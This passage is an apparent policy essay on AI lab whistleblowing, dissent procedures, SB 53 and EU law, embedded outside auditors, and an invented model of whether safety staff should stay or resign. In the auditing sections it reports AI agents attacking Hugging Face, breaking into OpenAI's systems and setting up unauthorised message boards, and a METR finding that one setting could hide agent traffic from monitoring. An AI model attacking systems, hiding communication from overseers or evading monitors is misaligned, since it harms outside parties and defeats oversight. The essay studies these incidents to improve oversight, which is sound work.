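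A lab also has fair reasons to say little about a particular case. A full account might reveal the secret in question, expose a colleague who gave evidence, or lead to a defamation lawsuit. But those reasons apply much less to the rules staff must follow. OpenAI could publish what staff may discuss with outside evaluators, on which channels and with whose approval, without saying anything about Korbak, Wang or Balesni. The three asked for something close to this in their letter, and the company said it agreed with their recommendations.

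## Dissent procedures, whistleblower law and outside auditors

More than two years before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, lab staff asked for clear rules on raising concerns. On 4 June 2024, soon after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name.

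The signatories argued that labs know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Staff could fill that gap, but broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company itself. Whistleblower law was little help because it focused on illegal acts, and no regulation yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked labs to commit to four things:

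1. Labs would not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
2. Labs would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Labs would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
4. Labs would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

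The fourth request is the most demanding for a company. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explained it by distinguishing trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from confidential information, which is anything non-public, including internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. A memo showing that executives had skipped a test would be confidential, but it would not be a trade secret because it would not help a rival build anything. The signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed.

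OpenAI and Anthropic had largely granted the first request by the end of that summer, at least in their standard contracts. Labs have since set up anonymous channels, though these mostly send reports to the company itself. No leading lab appears to have accepted the fourth request.

### What the labs promise now

In April 2024, OpenAI opened the Integrity Line, an anonymous telephone and web service for reporting concerns. Employees can use it at any hour if they would rather not go to their manager, human resources or the legal department. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible breaches of law or policy. Its Raising Concerns Policy bans retaliation and recognises staff's right to report to government agencies. The policy lists four agencies. Three deal with labour relations, discrimination and securities, so only the fourth, California's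 attorney general, has a role in catastrophic AI risk.

Anthropic's reporting policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Under the October 2024 version, staff can anonymously notify the executive in charge of the scaling policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who reports confirmed breaches to the board. Complaints about the officer's own conduct can go to a board member instead.

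In an undated comparison, AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, judged OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive that any frontier lab had published. It found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none. Those three may have internal policies, but outsiders, including people deciding whether to work there, can't check their terms.

Both published policies are weak because they deal mainly with rule-breaking. If an evaluator thinks a test complied fully with the safety policy but was too short to detect the target behaviour, that is a disagreement about judgement, and it is unclear whether anyone would have to respond to it. Anonymity also offers little protection in a small team. If only three people ran the test, their manager will have a fair idea who complained about it.

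### The law in California, Europe and Washington

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It was the first American law to protect lab staff who report catastrophic risks. The table compares it with European law and a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

| | SB 53 (California) | Whistleblower Directive (EU), applied to the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
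|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors |
| **What they can report** | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act's transparency rules | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and lapses that could let someone steal the technology |
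| **Whom they can tell** | The attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate | The employer, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Managers, regulators and Congress |
| **Who must respond** | Large labs, with monthly updates to the person who reported | The employer or authority, usually within three months | The Labor Department, if the employer retaliates |

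SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or escaping its developer's control. The law covers labs that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Covered labs with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Every quarter, they must share the reports and the lab's responses with officers and directors, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it.

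Under the Act, once an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That would make it much harder for the lab to win with a vague reason such as a loss of trust. But the protection depends on whom the employee told. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and the law's list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators or journalists.

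Protection also depends on the employee's job. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so he probably would not have counted as a covered employee under SB 53 when he warned about the race between labs. He would still have been protected if he had reported a breach of law, because an older section of California's Labor Code covers any employee who reports one to the government or to a manager. SB 53's narrow definition therefore matters most when conduct is dangerous but legal, since only staff with risk duties are protected for reporting that.

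SB 53 also outlaws some dangerous conduct that would otherwise be legal. Large labs must publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a published promise can now be illegal. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this duty. If the framework required a certain test and executives skipped it, any employee could report a breach. If it required only "appropriate" testing and executives cut the time from months to days, there might be no breach to report. An evaluator would then have to report the danger itself, with reasonable cause to think it specific and substantial. Suspecting that a shorter test might have missed something may not be enough.

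Nobody outside the labs and the attorney general's office yet knows how often staff have used these rights. The attorney general must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027.

European law protects far more people. From August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A worker who has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true can go straight to the authorities, and can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the makers of the largest models, accepts anonymous reports.

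The Directive still protects only people who report breaches of law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so some conduct that would be legal elsewhere is a breach in Europe. A bigger obstacle is that the Directive works through the employment law of each member state, and most lab researchers work in California or London. Since 1998, British law has protected workers who disclose in the public interest that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if the conduct is legal. That should help staff at Google DeepMind's headquarters, though the conditions are much stricter if they go to the press.

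Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House. The bill would let staff report a danger to public safety that had gone unaddressed without having to show that anyone had broken the law, a protection the Right to Warn signatories had found missing. Dismissed employees could win reinstatement and double back pay, and employment contracts could not waive these rights. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argued that OpenAI's dismissals show the risk of leaving labs to police themselves.

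Even a perfect whistleblower law mainly protects the person who speaks up. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 may well have protected them if their jobs involved managing such risks, but it did not require executives to act on the warning before testing went ahead.

### Two formal dissent procedures

A formal dissent procedure is a written process that requires an organisation to record and answer a professional objection, even when nobody has broken a rule. No leading lab appears to have published one, but some government bodies have run them for decades.

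At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, employees and contractors who disagree with an established position can file a differing professional opinion. They normally discuss the disagreement informally first. Managers then appoint a panel of three, choosing one member from names the objector suggests. The panel advises the head of the objector's office or region, who must decide in writing. An objector who is still unhappy can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations and can ask the NRC to publish the file.

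Staff use the procedure only a few times in most years, and few objectors get everything they want. An objection by Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, improved the agency's work, but only after a decade. From 1991, Hopenfeld argued that the agency was letting plants run with damaged steam generator tubes on weak technical grounds. In 2001 an advisory committee concluded that the agency could keep its approach, but that several of Hopenfeld's points had merit and needed more research.

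Michael Peck, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed an objection in 2013. He thought that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and wanted it shut until its owner showed otherwise. The panel disagreed, and in September 2014 the executive director rejected an appeal. The plant stayed open, but the agency had to set out its reasoning. Outsiders could read the file and judge it, which they can rarely do with a dispute inside an AI lab.

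In a 2018 study of reprisal and chilling effects among its staff, the NRC found that some people who had used its procedures for differing views believed their careers had suffered for it. These perceptions don't establish that managers punished anyone, but they can discourage future objectors as much as actual punishment would. In 2016 seven of the agency's electrical engineers bypassed the procedures and filed a petition of the kind open to any member of the public, over a design flaw that affected almost every American reactor.

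The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. American employees can use it to object to foreign policy, but not to complain about personnel matters. Messages go to the department's policy planning staff, who pass them to the Secretary of State and other senior officials. The department's rules require the staff to acknowledge a message within two working days and normally to send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The rules also forbid reprisals.

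US State Department officials have typically sent about four or five messages a year through the department's Dissent Channel, and the best-known ones mostly failed to change policy. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, which President Obama did not order. In January 2017, about 1,000 people signed a message opposing President Trump's ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries, and the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go. In July 2021, a month before Kabul fell, about two dozen officials at the embassy there warned that the Afghan government could fall soon after American troops left. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the message and replied.

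In April 1971, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, forwarded and endorsed a message in which 20 officials condemned American silence over mass killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger had Blood removed from the post, in a notorious case of apparent retaliation. The no-reprisals rule was new then, but such a rule protects dissenters only to the extent that senior people are willing to obey it.

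These cases are a biased sample, because a message that persuaded someone would probably never have leaked. They do show that an obligation to answer is much weaker than an obligation to change course. An objector who gets an answer still learns whether anyone has considered the point, and the answer creates a record that a later inquiry can find.

A lab would also have to decide much faster. Peck waited more than a year for a final decision, long enough for a lab to release several generations of models. A useful procedure would probably have to give a written answer before the launch in question, even if the full review came later.

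### Whether voice channels reduce quitting or harm

If a channel for raising concerns works, fewer people should leave in frustration, and the organisation should catch more of its mistakes. Researchers have tested both ideas, though not at AI labs.

*Employee Voice and Employee Retention* (Spencer, 1986) studied 111 American general hospitals. Hospitals that gave employees more ways to raise dissatisfaction formally, such as grievance procedures, suggestion schemes and meetings with management, had higher staff retention, with or without a union.

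That fits Hirschman's view of voice as an alternative to exit. But Spencer compared hospitals and did not test the effect of adding a channel. A hospital that sets up many channels may also pay better or have kinder managers, and staff may be staying for those reasons.

*Employee Voice, Human Resource Practices, and Quit Rates* (Batt, Colvin and Keefe, 2002) went further in separating the effect of employee voice channels from that of other working conditions. It used a 1998 survey of American telecommunications workplaces and controlled for pay and a wide range of personnel practices. Quit rates were lower in workplaces with a union and in those where more employees took part in problem-solving groups or self-directed teams. Dispute-resolution procedures in non-union workplaces had no significant link to quitting.

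An anonymous reporting line most resembles those last procedures, because the employer designs it, runs it and decides the outcome. Unions and self-directed teams give employees some control over decisions, and that control may be why people stay. This evidence also comes from a single survey, and it may be easier to organise a union or keep a team together where turnover is already low. Still, the survey gives little reason to expect a lab's hotline alone to keep disillusioned safety researchers from resigning.

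In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Steven Stubben and Kyle Welch matched records of more than a million internal reports with the later legal troubles of publicly traded American companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other firms. Firms whose staff made more reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and smaller government fines. According to Stubben and Welch's 2018 summary of the research, a firm one standard deviation above the average in its use of the system had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements.

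Managers may have learned of problems early and fixed them before anyone sued. Or well-run firms may both encourage reports and do less wrong, in which case the hotline is a result of good management. The study can't fully separate these explanations. Like Edmondson's comparison of drug errors in hospital units, though, it is evidence against assuming that more reports mean more wrongdoing. Lab directors who receive SB 53's quarterly updates should probably worry more about a sudden fall in the number of staff reports than about a rise.

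Lawsuits and fines also differ from the outcomes that matter most at labs. They follow many ordinary kinds of misconduct, and a large firm faces enough of them to reveal a statistical pattern. A catastrophe caused by an AI model might happen once or never, so no lab could show from its own record that a reporting channel had prevented one.

### Auditors inside the labs

Outside evaluators give staff concerns another way to reach people the lab doesn't control. Until 2026 they mostly tested models from a distance, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded auditor is an outside evaluator who has continuing access inside a lab, similar to an employee's.

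METR made the first attempt at Anthropic in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the lab's internal AI agents. METR found that changing one setting could disguise an agent's traffic and remove it from monitoring altogether. It judged that some weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

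OpenAI brought in two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research after the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes terms that gave OpenAI a good deal of control. The company set the dates under investigation and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR could say publicly whether a redaction mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

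The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure or question the main model involved, which the company had locked away after the attack. But OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' reasoning. It also extended the visit from two days to six, partly because the investigators had pointed out gaps in their data. METR admitted knowing that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, and said this had affected some of its drafting choices, though it stood by its conclusions. Two weeks later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI whether it had withheld any information from the two organisations.

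Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further and host a review team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. On 12 September, Sam Altman similarly promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days later the company listed the subjects it wanted assessors to cover and the principles they should follow, including time to fix problems before publication.

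In November OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
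| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

This is more access than OpenAI had given outsiders before, but less than Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind that attacked Hugging Face. But it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its complete findings.

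In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this sort of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. If it brings much broader access, the November terms will look like a cautious start.

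Charnock and colleagues had recommended stronger terms in September. They wanted evaluators to have continuous access and to receive whatever they asked for unless the lab gave a specific reason to refuse. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and take serious unresolved concerns to the board, and eventually to a government body. Charnock and colleagues accepted that this would take up lab staff's time and expose sensitive designs, and that auditors who spend years inside a lab could lose their independence. One remedy they proposed is for the auditors' colleagues who work elsewhere to review the embedded team's findings.

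### What auditors need from staff

Much of what an auditor needs to know isn't in any file. METR's investigators spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and several people told them that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, well before the period under investigation. Another researcher helped them check nearly 19 million entries that were missing from their copy of the data. Without such help, an auditor could spend most of a six-day visit working out what the data meant.

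OpenAI's current terms make these conversations harder. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI said that assessors could ask to speak to people who weren't on the list.

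Suppose, using invented figures, that five of a lab's 200 technical staff know that a monitor has stopped working, and the lab approves 20 of the 200 at random to talk to auditors. The chance that at least one of the five is approved is about 41 per cent. If each of them would mention the fault only half the time, the chance that the auditors hear of it is about 23 per cent. Approving the whole monitoring team would make that chance much higher, and leaving out known critics could make it lower.

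Under the terms Mowshowitz quoted, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The restriction is sensible, since an employee's passing remark may be wrong, but asking OpenAI to confirm a remark also reveals that somebody made it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't disclose the information itself.

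Charnock and colleagues warned that employees might censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. The October dismissals make that more likely at OpenAI, whatever the company's reasons for them, because Korbak had been METR's technical contact. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise and not to use their dismissal as a reason to give auditors less access. They also wanted clear rules. The approved list partly provides these, since people on it know they may talk, but everyone else has learned that the company will find out about an unplanned conversation.

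Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, which will require labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay for independent audits of their compliance from January 2028, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, supported the bill. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, has led AVERI since January 2026.

An auditor's legal right to inspect a company doesn't by itself give staff the right to talk to the auditor. At American nuclear plants, the law provides both. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, with an office on site, and any worker can walk in and raise a concern without asking the company first. Federal law forbids the company to punish workers for doing so. A researcher at an AI lab who wants to tell METR about a broken monitor has no protection as clear.

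## Staying or leaving: how the two effects compare

Employees who are thinking of resigning over safety have four effects to weigh. Their lab loses whatever influence they had, minus whatever a successor restores. Outsiders may learn something from the departure. The next job may also make AI safer, or more dangerous. And colleagues may speak up more, fall silent or follow them out. Put together:

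net effect of leaving = information gained by outsiders + value of the next job + effect on colleagues − influence lost after replacement

All four can be measured in points of protection. One point lowers the chance of a grave failure, such as the release of a model that goes on to kill many people, by one percentage point.

### Two invented cases

The numbers in these cases are invented. A release reviewer, who checks models before launch, has a 2 per cent chance each year of stopping a grave failure, or about 6 per cent over the three years the reviewer would stay if they didn't leave now. A replacement who was half as effective would have about a 3 per cent chance over the same period, so the reviewer's leaving lowers the chance of stopping a grave failure by about 3 percentage points. A researcher who is further from release decisions has a yearly chance of only 0.2 per cent, so on the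 same assumptions the researcher's leaving lowers it by about 0.3 points.

Either of them could resign with a public warning. If the warning has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a rule that cuts the risk by 10 points, it reduces the risk by 0.5 points on average. For now, this estimate leaves out the next job and the effect on colleagues.

| | Release reviewer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from staying three years | 6 points | 0.6 points |
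| Protection from a replacement | 3 points | 0.3 points |
| Cost of leaving | 3 points | 0.3 points |
| Gain from a public warning | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Net effect of leaving with a warning | −2.5 points | +0.2 points |

The reviewer should stay, and the researcher should leave and give the warning. If the researcher left quietly, the world would lose 0.3 points and gain nothing. The next table changes one assumption at a time to show where each answer flips.

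| Assumption | Leaving becomes better for the reviewer if it is | Staying becomes better for the researcher if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of stopping a grave failure | below 0.33% | above 0.33% |
| Time they would otherwise stay | under six months | over five years |
| Replacement's effectiveness | above 92% | below 17% |
| Value of the warning | above 3 points | below 0.3 points |

Staying is the better choice for the reviewer unless one of the reviewer's estimates is badly wrong. The case for the researcher leaving is much less secure, because staying becomes better if the warning has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a rule instead of 5. Even Jacob Coxon's warning had not led to a federal law three months later, so 2 per cent may be too high for an unknown researcher.

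Colleagues' reactions can also change the answer. If one equally placed colleague quietly follows the researcher out, the loss doubles to 0.6 points and staying is slightly better. But the resignation might also prompt the reviewer, who is staying, to object more often. If this raises the reviewer's yearly chance from 2 to 2.2 per cent, the lab gains 0.6 points over three years, which is more than the warning was worth.

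Nobody can measure a 2 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and people who enjoy their jobs will be tempted to overestimate it. The calculation also treats a one-point gain in protection at one lab as equal to a one-point gain from a rule that covers every lab, which undervalues the rule. It is mainly useful for showing which assumption two people disagree about.

### Arguments for working inside

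In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considered what safety-minded staff could do at a careless lab. He imagined a company in a great hurry that pays lip service to AI risk and employs ten people who are seriously worried about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The ten have little political capital and keep their jobs only as long as the company finds it easier to put up with them than to dismiss them.

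The ten worried employees therefore need safety measures that use few resources and hardly inconvenience anyone else. Shlegeris sometimes imagined them having 3 per cent of the company's compute. They could gather evidence of danger to persuade their colleagues, make it harder for a model to escape, and try to build a model trustworthy enough to take over some of the research. He wrote that "ten is much better than zero", and thought they could reduce the risk substantially if they were very thoughtful. Many more worried people would work outside the company than inside it, so he wanted outsiders to develop techniques that the ten could use with few resources.

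Readers of the essay doubted that the ten would get so much freedom. One, drawing on experience at Google, thought that almost every useful safety measure disrupts someone else's work, and estimated that the group would get closer to 0.3 per cent of compute. Another pointed out that 3 per cent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, even though OpenAI had at least said it cared about the problem. A company could also keep its teams from sharing information, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or give its most advanced project to a small trusted group.

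In a reply to the essay, someone who advises people thinking of leaving AI companies said they usually recommend staying if the lab has very few safety staff, though it depends on the person's skills. They don't extend this advice to Anthropic, because they think many other people there would try to put sensible safety measures in place anyway. On this view, a researcher who is nearly irreplaceable at one lab could be easily replaced at another. If nobody would replace the invented reviewer, the loss from leaving would be 6 points instead of 3.

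Joe Carlsmith made the case for joining a lab that takes the danger seriously. He moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) said his basic reason was that he believed this might be the best way for him to help. The job also suited his background, and he wanted to see firsthand what he had been writing about from a distance.

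He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and thought Anthropic itself might well play an important part in that. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try. He went through the main objections to his decision and conceded something to each.

| Objection | What Carlsmith concedes | Why he joined anyway |
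|---|---|---|
| Anthropic does more harm than good | It adds to the race, and he is less sure of its value than he would like | He expects it to do good overall, and thinks some people do good even at harmful companies |
| People should try to restrain the labs from outside | Some form of restraint is extremely important | The world also needs safety research, and labs can support restraint by sharing evidence of danger |
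| Anthropic already employs too many safety researchers | This is a real problem, and he is adding to it | This particular job is a much better fit for him there |
| The lab will limit what he says | Informal pressure may affect him too | Anthropic has to approve only what he writes about his work there |
| The job will distort his judgement | The company may be an echo chamber, and its shares give him a stake | He published his views first and will keep his finances in a state that lets him leave |
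| People will take his move as an endorsement | Some of this is probably inevitable | He published his disagreements with the company |

Carlsmith thinks nobody should be building superintelligence, but also that other companies will keep trying whether or not he takes the job. These views are consistent, though one reader, Greg Colbourn, understandably replied that the essay reads as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Carlsmith himself raises a weaker point in the case for joining. He is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost, and safety staff may matter most on those occasions.

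### The credibility objection

Critics of the labs broaden Carlsmith's last objection, arguing that safety staff help a lab by being there, whatever their research achieves. A company can justify building something dangerous by pointing to the respected people it employs to make it safe. Politicians who see those people still working there may assume that the danger is tolerable. Their presence also attracts young researchers who care about safety, some of whom end up making models more capable. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, a proposal for a joint work stoppage, raises the same worry, that the public may underestimate the risks because the people who know the technology best keep working on it.

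If every alignment researcher resigned on the same day and blamed the AI race, governments would notice, but a lab could probably survive the embarrassment. Much of the ordinary work of making a model follow instructions can pass for alignment research, and most of the people who do it aren't especially worried about catastrophe and wouldn't leave. The lab would still have a department with "alignment" in its name, but the staff would be less likely to object to the lab's decisions.

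When one person resigns from a lab with 200 safety researchers, without a mass walkout, the lab loses all of that person's influence but hardly any of its credibility. The objection about credibility therefore gives an unknown researcher little reason to resign alone. It gives a stronger reason to a famous researcher, whose name appears in the lab's publicity and whose former students apply to work there.

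The critics' objection also applies mainly to people who keep their worries to themselves. Evan Hubinger's position at Anthropic might reassure the public, but he has also said publicly that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and his job made that statement more believable. A safety researcher who describes promising results on podcasts, and never mentions thinking that the whole industry should stop, is a much better example of what the critics object to.

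### Speaking publicly while employed

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau wrote that many people who join labs to reduce AI risk privately think the race is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban on AGI. They argued that these people should say so in public and explain that a saner world would agree not to build AGI until someone knew how to do it safely. They did not make resignation a condition of speaking out.

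In his posts, Coxon asked other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He then asked, as quoted by Outlook Business, whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He did not tell them to resign, and a researcher could do what he asked while staying in the job.

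Some safety staff think public statements would do more harm than good. Managers dealing with an alarming headline may see the whole safety team as troublemakers and stop listening to it on technical matters. A well-argued internal memo might change more minds at less risk. Many safety researchers also stay silent about a ban because they don't support one, rather than out of fear. Some think alignment is solvable without a ban, and others think no government would enforce it properly.

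To compare speaking with leaving for the two invented employees, suppose a public statement from someone still in the job is worth 0.4 points, a little less than a resignation because the speaker gives up less. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance the lab dismisses or sidelines the speaker.

| | Stay and say nothing | Speak publicly and stay | Resign with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release reviewer | 0 | +0.1 points | −2.5 points |
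| Researcher | 0 | +0.37 points | +0.2 points |

With these numbers, speaking is the best choice for both the reviewer and the researcher. For the reviewer, it is only slightly better than the alternatives, and it stops being the best choice if the chance of losing the job or its influence rises above about 13 per cent. The researcher has so little influence to lose that speaking would bring a small gain even if dismissal were certain. This suggests that the staff with the least influence inside a lab should be the most willing to speak outside it, although journalists are also least likely to quote them.

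People who stay can also strengthen a leaver's warning. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, argues that Coxon's warning spread so far because people still at the labs confirmed it, which turned one man's claim into a disclosure. Timing and the Hugging Face attack probably mattered at least as much. Still, if everyone who agreed with Coxon had left, nobody inside could have backed him. The value of one more departure therefore depends on how many sympathetic people remain to confirm what the leaver says.

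Public agreement doesn't guarantee a change of course. According to paddo's blog post, Dario Amodei told CNN five days after the resignation that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had suggested that the problem might require a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote in an essay published the day before the interview that slowing down didn't mean halting training. He also invited outside evaluators into the company in that essay, so the blog post is too harsh in concluding that his agreement changed nothing, but Coxon had asked for a good deal more.

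### Why people who agree about the danger choose differently

Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger, but one left and the other stayed. According to The Next Web, Coxon decided that the usual reasoning, that a less careful rival would take over if Anthropic stopped, no longer justified working there, while Hubinger decided that it did. Their different choices must therefore come from something other than their estimates of the danger.

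Much depends on whether executives listen to insiders when the stakes are high. The reviewer's 2 per cent could combine a 10 per cent yearly chance that a grave fault arises, a 50 per cent chance that the reviewer notices it, and a 40 per cent chance that executives then act. Suppose that executives act on 40 per cent of ordinary warnings, but on only 5 per cent when a major launch is at stake. If grave faults mostly come to light just before major launches, the yearly figure is really 0.25 per cent. Leaving then gives up a little under 0.4 points, which is less than the warning is worth, so the reviewer should leave. A reviewer who has won several small arguments could easily miss this, because those wins are weak evidence of how executives would respond just before a major launch.

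The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Executives reportedly went ahead despite staff warnings before the Hugging Face attack but slowed work on a dangerous model after it, so they may listen to staff more once a disaster has happened.

People also disagree about how working at a lab affects people's judgement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Coxon on one way it might go wrong. He said that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped people justify pressing on. Someone whose colleagues believe that a reckless rival is weeks behind will find it easy to conclude that their own work is necessary.

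Company procedures can have a similar effect without changing anyone's beliefs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checking papers for anything unflattering. Most of the comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and the former employee thought the process influenced which projects people were willing to take on. A researcher could remain just as worried and still gradually move towards topics that pass review quickly.

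But insiders also learn things that outsiders can't, and a change of mind may be a correction. Carlsmith refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions in advance. Employees find it hard to tell whether they have learned something or merely fitted in, and writing down predictions before joining would help. A more relaxed view is probably justified if their predictions about the lab's conduct turned out too gloomy. If the predictions were accurate and they feel more relaxed anyway, the change is probably due partly to fitting in.

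Whether staff are replaceable depends on where the replacement comes from. If the new reviewer is a recent graduate who would otherwise have worked in finance, the world gains a safety worker. If the lab hires the reviewer from an outside evaluator, the evaluator loses one, and the total loss from the resignation is greater than the 3 points visible at the lab. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so the second kind of replacement is probably common. However, an unknown researcher at a lab with hundreds of applicants may overestimate how much would be lost if they left.

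People disagree most deeply about whether the lab does harm by existing. Carlsmith compared the present industry with one without Anthropic and felt worse about the second, though he noted that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Someone who thinks the industry would be better without Anthropic will see much safety work as help for a harmful company. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly for safety, but it also made chatbots far more useful and helped start the commercial race.

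A small amount of such harm is enough to justify leaving in the invented researcher's case. If the researcher's work speeds up dangerous development by 0.2 points a year more than a replacement's would, staying three more years does 0.6 points of harm, twice the 0.3 points of protection lost by leaving. The researcher should then leave even without a warning. For the reviewer to do the same, staying would have to cause more than one point of extra harm a year, which is hard to believe of someone whose job is to stop releases. The objection that a lab is harmful is therefore much stronger against research jobs than against jobs checking models.

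### Conditions for resigning

Employees can stay for now and decide in advance what would make them leave. This guards against a problem that Hirschman saw in officials during the Vietnam War, who could always find a reason to stay a little longer. A lab usually becomes less cautious gradually. It might shorten one test, then postpone a safeguard, then move the head of safety down a level, and at each step an employee can reasonably think the change is too small to resign over.

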